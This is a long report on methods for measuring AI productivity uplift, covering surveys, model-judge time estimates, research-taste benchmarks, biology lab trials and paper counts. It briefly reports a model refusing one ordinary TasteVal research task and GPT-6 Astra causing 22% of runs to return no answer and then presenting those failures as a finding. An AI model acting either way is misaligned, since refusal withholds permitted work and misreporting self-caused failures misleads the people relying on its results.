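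Asking about hours saved seems to produce much lower figures. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains in which technical staff said that a coding agent had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. In a 40-hour week, the same work would have taken 50 hours without the agent, an uplift of 1.25. A worker with a 3x speed gain would have to report saving 80 hours, and people may hesitate to say that they saved more hours than they worked. The figures could also differ because the two surveys covered different people and each JetBrains answer concerned a single tool.

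Even those 10 hours may not all have been freed for other work, because some may have been counted for tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 44 descriptions of work that people had done only because the agent existed. Many involved unfamiliar code, or tasks that would otherwise have waited or gone to someone else. Only one respondent said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Respondents were asked for examples of work they did only because of the agent, so the answers don't show how common such work is.

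### How far to trust the answers

METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, although it paid roughly 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part, so the medians may not apply to technical workers in general.

To find careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for anomalies, such as one answer implying that AI helped and another implying that it hurt. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents. About a third of respondents had no anomalies, and the most common anomaly was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Most of the main results don't depend on the cut-off for removing people, but the 3x median for speed can change with it.

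The value answers were moderately correlated with one another, which is some evidence that respondents had a stable belief in mind, but not that the belief was right. In retrospect, respondents estimated their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. This is close to what the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial believed at about that time, even though AI was slowing them down.

METR looked more closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more:

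- Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Two described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
- Two gave too little information to judge.

Seven people are too few to show how much ordinary respondents exaggerate, but none of the seven clearly supported a tenfold gain in value.

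METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

The survey also asked how much of a month's salary people would give up to keep AI for that month, and the median answer was 29%. This seems broadly consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because most of the benefit of a worker's extra output goes to the employer. For a future survey, METR suggests asking employers instead, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that the question has real consequences.

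METR also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, how much more value employees produce with AI. Managers are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost, and METR expects their answers to be less biased. They also see some downsides that individual workers leave out. At JetBrains, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and dealing with it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Agarwal and colleagues found that team leads reported this more often than others. However, managers may not know how long each task takes, and those who argued for buying the tools have a reason to think they work.

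### Asking a model

A *model judge* here is an AI model that estimates how long a person would have needed for a piece of work. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a record of the work, such as a chat, a coding agent's transcript or a merged code change.
2. Identify the tasks in it and decide which ones succeeded.
3. Have the judge estimate how long a skilled person would have needed for the successful tasks without AI.
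4. Measure or estimate how long the user spent with AI.
5. Divide the first time by the second.

Suppose a researcher spends three hours working with an agent. The judge decides that she fixed a data loader, which would have taken two hours by hand, and built a plotting tool, which would have taken four. A third task, which she abandoned, counts as zero. The ratio is 6/3 = 2, and it measures uplift only on the new tasks she did with AI.

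Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this method to 100,000 conversations on the company's chat service. Claude estimated that the tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI and that AI cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speed uplift. The estimated reduction ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

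Claude also estimated the time people spent with AI from information such as the number of messages and realistic reading and typing speeds, so both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio are estimates by the same model.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. Rewording the instructions changed the estimates little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. Anthropic then gave Claude the titles and descriptions, but not the code, for 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. The correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual time was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers' own estimates.

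But a correlation can't show whether the estimates are too high overall. If a judge's estimates were all double the true times, the correlation would be 1, but every calculated uplift would be twice its true value. The check also covered only software tasks, and only the time without AI.

### Transcripts and merged code

METR had better data on the time people spent with AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. One model summarized the agent's actions but kept the code changes, and a second model estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the same work. The second model's instructions excluded failed work, time spent setting up agents, and the repair of trivial bugs that the agent itself had introduced.

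METR measured time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Its best estimates of the resulting ratios for individuals ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, and the range widened to about 1.5 to 13 when METR allowed for variation between days.

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff, 26 of which were by people assessing their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates, and usually higher. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All of their answers were below the judge's best estimates. METR therefore treats its ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift. The ratios could help distinguish a 10x saving from a 100x saving, but not 2x from 3x.

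Epoch AI used public data on 41 core contributors to the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an engineer working without AI would need to produce exactly the same change. Epoch AI spread the median estimate evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved parts of the change, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

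| Quarter | Days with contributions | Days with at least 12 estimated hours | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are right, nobody could have done a 24-hour day's work by hand in one day, even without sleeping, and an engineer who did it in eight hours had a speed uplift of at least 3 that day. But Epoch AI did not know how many hours people worked, so it could not calculate an average uplift. The 2.0% figure for spring 2025 represents only two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% is better evidence of a change.

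The share of days with more than 24 hours of estimated work also depends heavily on how high the judges' estimates run overall. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates had been twice as high, 25% of days in the last quarter would have exceeded 24 hours instead of 8%. The rise over time is less sensitive to this problem, because the same judges assessed every quarter. The daily totals could also be wrong if someone worked on a change for three days but saved it only once, because all of its hours would then fall on one day. Epoch AI has no true times to check any of this against, and treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

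Some uses of model judges need only a rough ranking of tasks. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI used estimated human time to sort its researchers' tasks by difficulty, and found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 25.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI calls these estimates directional, not exact. Uplift is harder to estimate because it depends on the number of hours each task would take, not just on how the tasks rank.

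### Tasks that people chose because they had AI

The most serious bias comes from counting the full time that Cadillac tasks would have taken by hand. These are tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster. In one part of METR's validation, a staff member judged that they would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI. Those pull requests made up about 47% of the estimated time.

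Suppose work that would take ten hours without AI takes two with it, a ratio of 5. If 47% of the ten hours is extra work that nobody would have done without AI, and it has no value, the ratio falls to 5.3/2 ≈ 2.7. That extra work probably has some value, so the gain should be between 2.7 and 5.

The largest ratios of estimated time without AI to time spent can come from tasks that people would have scaled down without AI. In METR's most extreme transcript, someone sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools for organizing knowledge. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes without AI, 196 times as long as the person spent. Without AI, a sensible person would probably have tried only three or four of the tools.

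Estimates of time saved can overstate productivity gains even when work is sorted into categories. Anthropic combined its estimates with the share of work that falls under each task in the O\*NET database, and estimated that AI could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year for a decade. But METR (2026) points out that one O\*NET task covers all kinds of invoices, reports and memos. Claude might write a memo from supplied notes five times as fast without helping much with other documents. If people then write more memos of that kind, the total time they spend on documents may stay the same, and the fivefold speedup will greatly overstate their gain.

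Transcripts also leave out the time when people don't use AI. The METR staff member with the lowest ratio, 2.1, used Claude Code for about 1.3 hours on an active day. If AI didn't help with anything else in an eight-hour day, the uplift for the whole day was about 1.2. This correction is small for a person who uses an agent nearly all day.

### Checking that the record misses

Chat transcripts leave out work the user does afterward, such as testing the code or showing the memo to a colleague. Anthropic asked Claude to account for this work when it was directly relevant, but the transcripts contain no record of it. METR's ten-minute windows also miss some checking. If a developer reads code for half an hour without typing a message, most of that time isn't counted.

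Work time missing from the record can change the result a lot. Suppose a task would take two hours by hand, and the record shows 20 minutes of work with AI. The ratio is 6. If the user also spent 40 minutes checking the result elsewhere, the true ratio is 2.

The windows can also count too much time, since they include the full ten minutes when a developer types one short message and leaves for coffee. It is hard to say which error is larger. None of these estimates include the time other people spend checking the work or dealing with bad AI-written material. A company could measure some of this by matching transcripts with code-review logs and screen recordings.

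### Failed sessions

A failed session adds to the time spent with AI but produces nothing useful. METR's method handles this correctly when the judge detects the failure, because it includes the session's time and counts its output as zero. But the judge tended to count a session as successful when the user left without complaining. It also evaluated each transcript separately, so it could miss that one session was a second attempt at the same task.

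For example, suppose a user spends half an hour on a failed attempt, then opens a new session and succeeds in another half hour. The task would have taken three hours by hand, so the true ratio is 3. If the judge counts both attempts as successes, the estimated ratio is 6.

Anthropic (2026) later tried to account for failed tasks. Claude judged that 67% of the tasks in chat conversations succeeded, and 49% of the requests that businesses' software sent to the model directly. Multiplying the time savings by these success rates lowered the estimated rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for direct requests.

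That may still be too generous, because failed attempts can also waste time. Suppose AI usually cuts a one-hour task to 12 minutes, but a third of attempts fail and leave nothing usable. In those cases, the user loses 12 minutes and then needs the full hour. The average time is 12 + 0.33 × 60 ≈ 32 minutes, a saving of 47%, whereas multiplying the 80% saving by the success rate gives 54%. Either figure implies an uplift of about 2, far below the original 5.

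### Errors in the judge's estimates

In Anthropic's test on software tasks, Claude overestimated how long short tasks would take and underestimated long ones, and it tended to overestimate overall. A study that relied on such estimates would therefore tend to overstate uplift on short tasks, but could understate it on projects that take weeks, which account for many of the hours in research. Other evidence suggests that models can also overestimate longer work. *WeirdML time horizons*, which used models to predict how long machine-learning tasks would take a researcher, found predictions well above the writer's own estimates for three tasks, with the largest gap for the highest scores.

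People also estimate task times poorly. The sceptical blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that 66% of human estimates for tasks of a few hours are within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% are within a factor of four. METR's 34 human labels probably contain errors of this size, so a judge could match them perfectly and still be inaccurate.

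Averaging over many tasks does not remove all of the error, even if the judge is as likely to guess too high as too low. Suppose two tasks would each take 4 hours without AI, and the judge guesses double the true time for one and half for the other. The estimates are 8 and 2 hours, so the total is 10 hours instead of 8, or 25% too high.

The judge's estimates may also be too high because they are for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff mostly worked on things they specialized in. If a task would take the generic engineer three hours without AI and the specialist two, the judge's estimate overstates the specialist's uplift by 50%.

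Wordy code is a particular problem for judges that read only the finished change. Code written with AI can be wordier, as Kwa's line counts from METR's early-2025 trial suggest, so a person working by hand might have written less code for the same task. Epoch AI told its judges that line counts are a weak guide to effort, but it also asked them how long the exact change would take. If code became wordier between 2025 and 2026, that could also explain some of the rise in Epoch AI's figures.

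*BRIDGE (2026)* estimates a task's difficulty from which AI models can solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time, so no judge has to estimate the hours. The predictions fitted the available human times well for two sets of benchmark tasks. The method needs results from several models on the same task, so it suits benchmarks better than a researcher's one-off requests.

### Parallel sessions

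METR counted each ten-minute window of a person's time only once, however many agent sessions were active. The heaviest user averaged 2.3 main agents at a time and had a ratio of 11.6. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5, with ratios from 2.1 to 6.3.

That user spent about 11 hours a day with Claude Code, so the judge's estimates imply that an active day's work would have taken roughly 130 hours without AI. A few extreme transcripts do not seem to explain this, since his mean and median ratios were fairly close. He wrote detailed plans that let agents run alone for one to three hours while he started other sessions. This may be a real skill that saves a lot of time, but someone with ten sessions open may also fill them with less valuable tasks, and a judge reading one transcript at a time can't tell whether two agents have done the same work.

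METR also warns that its trials may miss gains from parallel work, because developers did one task at a time. It suggests letting participants work on several at once, or giving them larger tasks that they can divide among agents.

### What calibration would need

To correct a judge's estimates, researchers need tasks for which they know how long people take without AI. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal (2026)*, a benchmark of office tasks, collected such times from 20 recruited workers. At least two workers did each task without AI, and a third did it if their times differed substantially. The benchmark averages the two shortest valid times, which limits the influence of unusually slow attempts but also makes the typical worker look faster.

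Researchers could give such tasks to the judge without the recorded times, then fit

log T = a + b × log J

where J is the judge's estimate, T is the time people actually took, and a and b are numbers that researchers choose to fit the data. Suppose tasks that the judge puts at one hour really take half an hour, while those it puts at four hours really take four. Then b = 1.5, and a two-hour estimate should become about 1.4 hours. Dividing every estimate by the same number would not correct both the short and the long tasks.

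The calibration tasks also have to resemble the work that the judge will assess. A judge's accuracy on office tasks is little evidence of its accuracy on debugging a training run. The judge should also see the same kind of record in calibration as in the assessment, since Epoch AI notes that METR's check on full transcripts doesn't apply to judges that read only code changes. Ideally, one person would do each task without AI and another would do it with AI. The judge would then read the second person's transcript and estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, and researchers would compare that estimate with the first person's time.

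Paying people $150 an hour to do fifty four-hour tasks without AI would cost $30,000. Long tasks are the most useful, because small samples have so few of them, but a single 40-hour task would cost $6,000. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a cheaper design, in which people do tasks with the latest AI and researchers only estimate the time without it. For example, researchers might estimate that a simple JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours without AI. The time with AI would be measured, but the 80-hour estimate would still need checking.

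Some members of a team would have to do some of their own tasks without AI to show whether the judge is right about that team, because calibration on outside tasks can't show this. A company could randomly choose 5% of tasks for people to do by hand, after recording the worker's own forecast. If AI makes the team twice as fast, this adds about 5% to its total hours. If AI makes it five times as fast, it adds 20%, so the check adds a larger share of hours as AI improves.

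Getting people to agree also becomes harder. If workers withheld tasks, as in METR's follow-up trial, the company would have the fewest true times for the tasks where AI helps most. To avoid this, it would have to draw the 5% from all of the team's work and pay people enough to accept the result of the draw.

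## Measures for research work other than coding

Even a well-calibrated model judge needs a finished piece of work to assess, such as a merged code change, and much of research doesn't produce one. A researcher who spends a week working out that an experiment isn't worth running may have done her most useful work of the month, but the only record may be a message to a colleague.

### Why research is harder to score than code

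Programmers can test code the day they write it, but the value of a research decision may only become clear months later, when a company trains its next model. By then, many other things have changed too.

Most of the value of research tends to come from a few findings. Suppose a team finishes 50 projects a year, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a major improvement. The team would have no major improvements in 36% of years. If AI doubled the chance for each project, the team would still have none in 13% of years. To detect the doubling reliably, researchers would need to follow about 25 such teams with AI and 25 without it for a year.

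Counts also give good and bad work equal weight, and they usually leave out negative results. An experiment showing that an idea doesn't work can save a company an expensive training run, but it appears in the records only as two weeks of unmerged code.

For these reasons, most studies measure one stage of research at a time and use a substitute for value that they can observe sooner.

### Choosing and interpreting experiments

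*Research taste* is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes each experiment but writes no code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out every experiment and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

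Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent with the same computing budget. They then compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed to reach a score / computing hours the model needed to reach it

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the worse one. The worse attempt counts as having used its full 40 hours, and the better one counts only the hours it took to reach that score. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert instead reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over six attempts per task and then over tasks. Because the ratio is not very informative for models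 far from human level, they compare each such model with another released at about the same time and multiply the ratios.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers for different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Adding new tasks would therefore narrow the interval much more than repeating the same ones.

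A measure of efficiency has an advantage over the number of experiments per researcher, which OpenAI tracks, because someone who chooses experiments badly may need to run more of them. But the choice of measure matters a lot even within TasteVal. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores, relative to the experts' and ignoring compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because progress within an attempt slows over time, so a slightly better model may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

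The test favours the experts in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average model attempt with the best expert attempt, so the multiplier relative to a typical expert would be higher. Attempts by Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, while expert attempts cost $9,123.

Other features of TasteVal probably favour the models. Every task came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, and the experts the model was compared with had seen the scoring method. The tasks also supplied the research problem, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose one.

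### Why 2.3 is not an uplift

TasteVal compares a model working alone with a person designing experiments without AI. To measure uplift, Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed a group of experts who could consult the model. An expert who let Opus 5.5 make every decision should do about as well as the model alone, while one who ignored it would gain nothing.

A person and a model might also do better together than either does alone. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then disregarded any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. An expert who added this check but otherwise followed the model's decisions might do better than either alone. METR's fixed-task pilot studied people working with AI, but it compared two models on one task and had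 no group without AI.

Letting Opus 5.5 design all of a company's experiments would probably speed up research by less than a factor of 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn treat better experimental taste as equivalent to more computing power. Greenblatt's formula gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, so 2.3 times as much computing power speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45. This estimate assumes that results from a single chip carry over to large clusters, and that the company's own researchers are as good as the best experts in the test.

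### Generating and judging ideas

Researchers usually assess ideas by having experts rate them without knowing who wrote them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared project proposals written by 49 language-technology researchers with proposals a model wrote on the same topics. Expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel (5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

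The same researchers then tested whether those ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI idea. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The study is poor evidence about current AI because the model dates from 2024, but it is much better evidence that a proposal's rating can be a misleading substitute for the value of the research. Carrying out the ideas took at least 4,300 hours of skilled work, which explains why such studies are rare.

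Ratings are also noisy. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can tell which of several AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It uses human agreement as the standard because nobody knows which proposals are better. Experts' preferences at first matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussing disagreements and keeping only strongly held judgements raised this to 68%. On the final 92 comparisons, experienced researchers would be right an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The 77% figure may exaggerate how well people judge proposals in ordinary work, where they can't discard the hard cases.

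Another approach compares AI's ideas with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines more than 90,000 AI proposals and finds that they match research communities' choices much less well than people's own ideas do. The models were better at finding the directions a community would work on than at turning them into the specific approaches it would pursue. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. However, this method penalizes good ideas that nobody else has had, which could be the most valuable.

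Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas more directly. They had a model classify 540 of the final solutions that AI produced in TasteVal by how far each departed from published work. Most tuned a known method or combined several. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. The absence of inventions may therefore reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing, and it doesn't show that models are less inventive than people.

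None of these studies measures how much AI improves researchers' ideas. To find out, experimenters would have to randomize AI access among researchers, then carry out a random sample of the ideas from each group.

### Hands-on laboratory work

In laboratory sciences, AI can explain a technique, but a person still has to perform it. Whether novices can perform it with AI's help matters for safety as well as productivity, because the skills can be misused.

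*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks. A random half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

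Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. Because so few participants succeeded, detecting even a doubling of the completion rate would have taken roughly 320 people in each group.

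The results for partial progress were more favourable. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues decided on that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Overall, the results suggest a modest benefit from mid-2025 models but are also consistent with no benefit.

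Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten staff members with no laboratory experience had two attempts at a task. Four of the five with AI succeeded, as did three of the five without it. Ten people are far too few to measure an effect, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden one. The task was also easy enough that most people could do it without AI, which left little room for improvement. The larger trial had the opposite problem, with tasks so hard that few people in either group finished.

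Both studies tested novices. Experienced scientists already have the manual skills the novices lacked, so AI might save them less time at the bench but more in planning and analysis.

### Analysis and judgement

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work, which includes research design and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round used 11 tasks. Each model had one attempt per task, no human help, and about as much background information as a new employee would have.

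In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff scored AI models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

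In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

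These scores can't be converted into uplift, because the value of a flawed report depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours by hand, and an AI draft of it meets 65% of the criteria. If she can check and correct the draft in four hours, her speed uplift is 2.5. If a draft with the same score rests on a faulty experiment, like the one with the answer limit, she may spend three hours on it before discovering that she has to start again by hand, and her uplift is 10/13 ≈ 0.8.

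The average score can also understate how much of the job AI has taken over. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch staff now partly automate making such charts. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the average may stay low while people do less and less of the original job.

### Scientists' time

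A survey can cover every stage of research at once, if people can judge how much time AI saves them. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues), a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. For someone who works 40 hours a week, saving seven hours would mean doing 47 hours of work in 40, an uplift of about 1.2.

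This figure has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and two of the three organizations behind it belong to a company that sells AI. The answers about backlogs are more informative. About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

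Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test all of them. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 13. Its backlog grows by 7 a month, but it tests 30% more hypotheses. Counting the hypotheses it thinks of would suggest that its output had doubled. The true gain could be more than 30% if AI helps the laboratory choose which 13 to test, or less if the laboratory now has to sort through more bad ones.

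### Counting papers

Papers are easy to count, and the records go back decades. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of abstracts to identify when researchers began writing with AI. Afterwards, these researchers posted more papers than similar researchers who did not appear to use AI: about a third more on one large preprint server and over 50% more on two others.

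Some of that increase could be real. If writing takes 30 of the 100 hours a paper requires, and AI makes it three times as fast, each paper takes 80 hours and the same researcher can do 25% more research. But faster writing also makes more results worth writing up. A scientist with ten results a year might once have published only the best four, because the others did not justify 30 hours of writing each. If writing takes only ten hours, she might publish seven. Her count rises by 75%, even if she has done no more research. The extra papers are like Cadillac tasks, with some value but less than the papers she would have written anyway. Some may report negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which can save other people time.

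AI also makes weak papers harder to recognize. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that the relationship reversed among papers written with AI. If reviewers still take polished prose as a sign of quality, they will accept more weak papers, which will inflate counts of accepted papers too.

Selection effects can make comparisons between people misleading. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. The data include decades of machine-learning methods as well as chatbots, and scientists with more money, students and ambition are probably more likely to adopt new methods. The paper also reports that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics, a harm to science as a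 whole that individual publication counts don't measure.

Citation counts reflect quality but take years to accumulate, and authors can inflate them by citing themselves. Tracking which discoveries lead to patents and products would come closer to measuring value, but the best-known paper to attempt this for AI, on materials science, has been withdrawn. Paper counts are an especially poor guide to research inside AI companies, which keep many of their most valuable findings secret.

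### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Delay | How easy to game | Closeness to research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at designing experiments | Days | Hard while the tasks stay secret | Fairly close for set problems with clear scores |
| Blind ratings of ideas | Weeks | Fairly easy, since good presentation can raise ratings | Weak, because ratings can change once people carry out the ideas |
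| Reviews of ideas after people carry them out | Months | Harder, because the results have to hold up | Closer, though reviewers can still misjudge importance |
| Success in laboratory trials | Months | Hard, if assessors don't know who had AI | Close for practical skill, but not for choosing what to study |
| Expert grading of realistic tasks | Days to weeks | Moderately easy, if developers train models on similar tasks | Fairly close, but excludes the time people spend correcting mistakes |
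| Self-reported time saved | None | Very easy | Weak, since saved time may not go into research |
| Paper counts | Months to years | Very easy | Weak, and weaker as writing gets easier |

Organizations could use the slow measures to check the quick ones. For example, a company might have experts rate 100 proposals and then carry out 30 of them, chosen at random so that the sample includes some with poor ratings. At 100 hours each, this would take 3,000 hours instead of 10,000. Thirty projects are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.5 between ratings and results, but the company could easily miss a weaker one. It would also have to repeat the check as models improve, because AI may improve faster at writing persuasive proposals than at having good ideas.

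## Why published estimates conflict and how to combine them

The table below lists the main estimates as factors, so a number above 1 means that AI helped.

| Study | Result | Quantity | Unit | Population | Date of tools | Comparison | Funder or data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2.3 | Speed on a set task | Person | 95 freelance programmers | 2022 | Random group without AI | GitHub, which makes the tool |
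| Paradis and colleagues | 1.3 | Speed on a set task | Person | 96 Google engineers | 2024 | Random half without AI | Google, which makes the tools |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.26 | Pull requests per week | Person or team | Almost 5,000 developers | 2022–2023 | Random group not yet invited to use AI | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and two other companies |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | 0.84 | Speed on own tasks | Task | 16 open-source developers | Early 2025 | Random tasks without AI | METR, a nonprofit |
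| Becker and colleagues, follow-up | 1.22 | Speed on own tasks | Task | Ten of the same developers | Late 2025 | Random tasks without AI | METR |
| He and colleagues | 1.29 | Lines of code added per month | Project | 806 open-source projects | 2024–2025 | Similar projects that did not adopt | Public records |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 1.14–1.42 | Pull requests per month | Person | 802 developers at one company | 2025–2026 | Before adoption, and later adopters | The company's records |
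| Anthropic, merged code | 8 | Lines merged per engineer per day | Company | Anthropic's engineers | Mid-2026 | The same company in 2024 | Anthropic |
| METR survey, speed | 3 | Reported speed | Person | 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | Workers' guesses | METR |
| METR survey, value | 1.4–2 | Reported value | Person | The same workers | Early 2026 | Workers' guesses | METR |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 1.2 | Reported hours saved | Person | 637 scientists | 2026 | Scientists' guesses | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech |
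| Anthropic, conversations | 5 | Speed on tasks done with AI | Conversation | 100,000 chats | 2025 | A model's guesses | Anthropic |
| METR, transcripts | 1.5–13 | Speed on tasks done with an agent | Person | Seven METR staff | January 2026 | A model's guesses | METR |

Copying results into such a table can also introduce sign errors. METR's first trial estimated that developers took 19% longer with AI, while its follow-up estimated that returning developers took 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* lists these results as −19% and −18% and describes the estimate as essentially unchanged, although the effect reversed direction.

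### Splitting the disagreement into parts

METR's survey respondents reported a speed gain of 3x, while Becker and colleagues first measured 0.84, a gap of about 3.6-fold. The survey also asked about value, and one of those questions covered several years. The median answers were 2x for March 2026 and 1.3x for March 2025, when the trial was under way. The gap therefore splits into three steps of similar size:

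- Asking about value instead of speed lowers the survey figure from 3 to 2, a factor of 1.5.
- Asking about early 2025 instead of early 2026 lowers it from 2 to 1.3, another factor of about 1.5.
- The remaining difference, between 1.3 and 0.84, is also a factor of about 1.5.

The developers in the trial overestimated their own speed by about the same factor, since they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and measured effects from the same people. The match may be a coincidence, since the survey covered different people, relied on their memories of 2025, and asked about value, which can increase more than speed on old tasks does.

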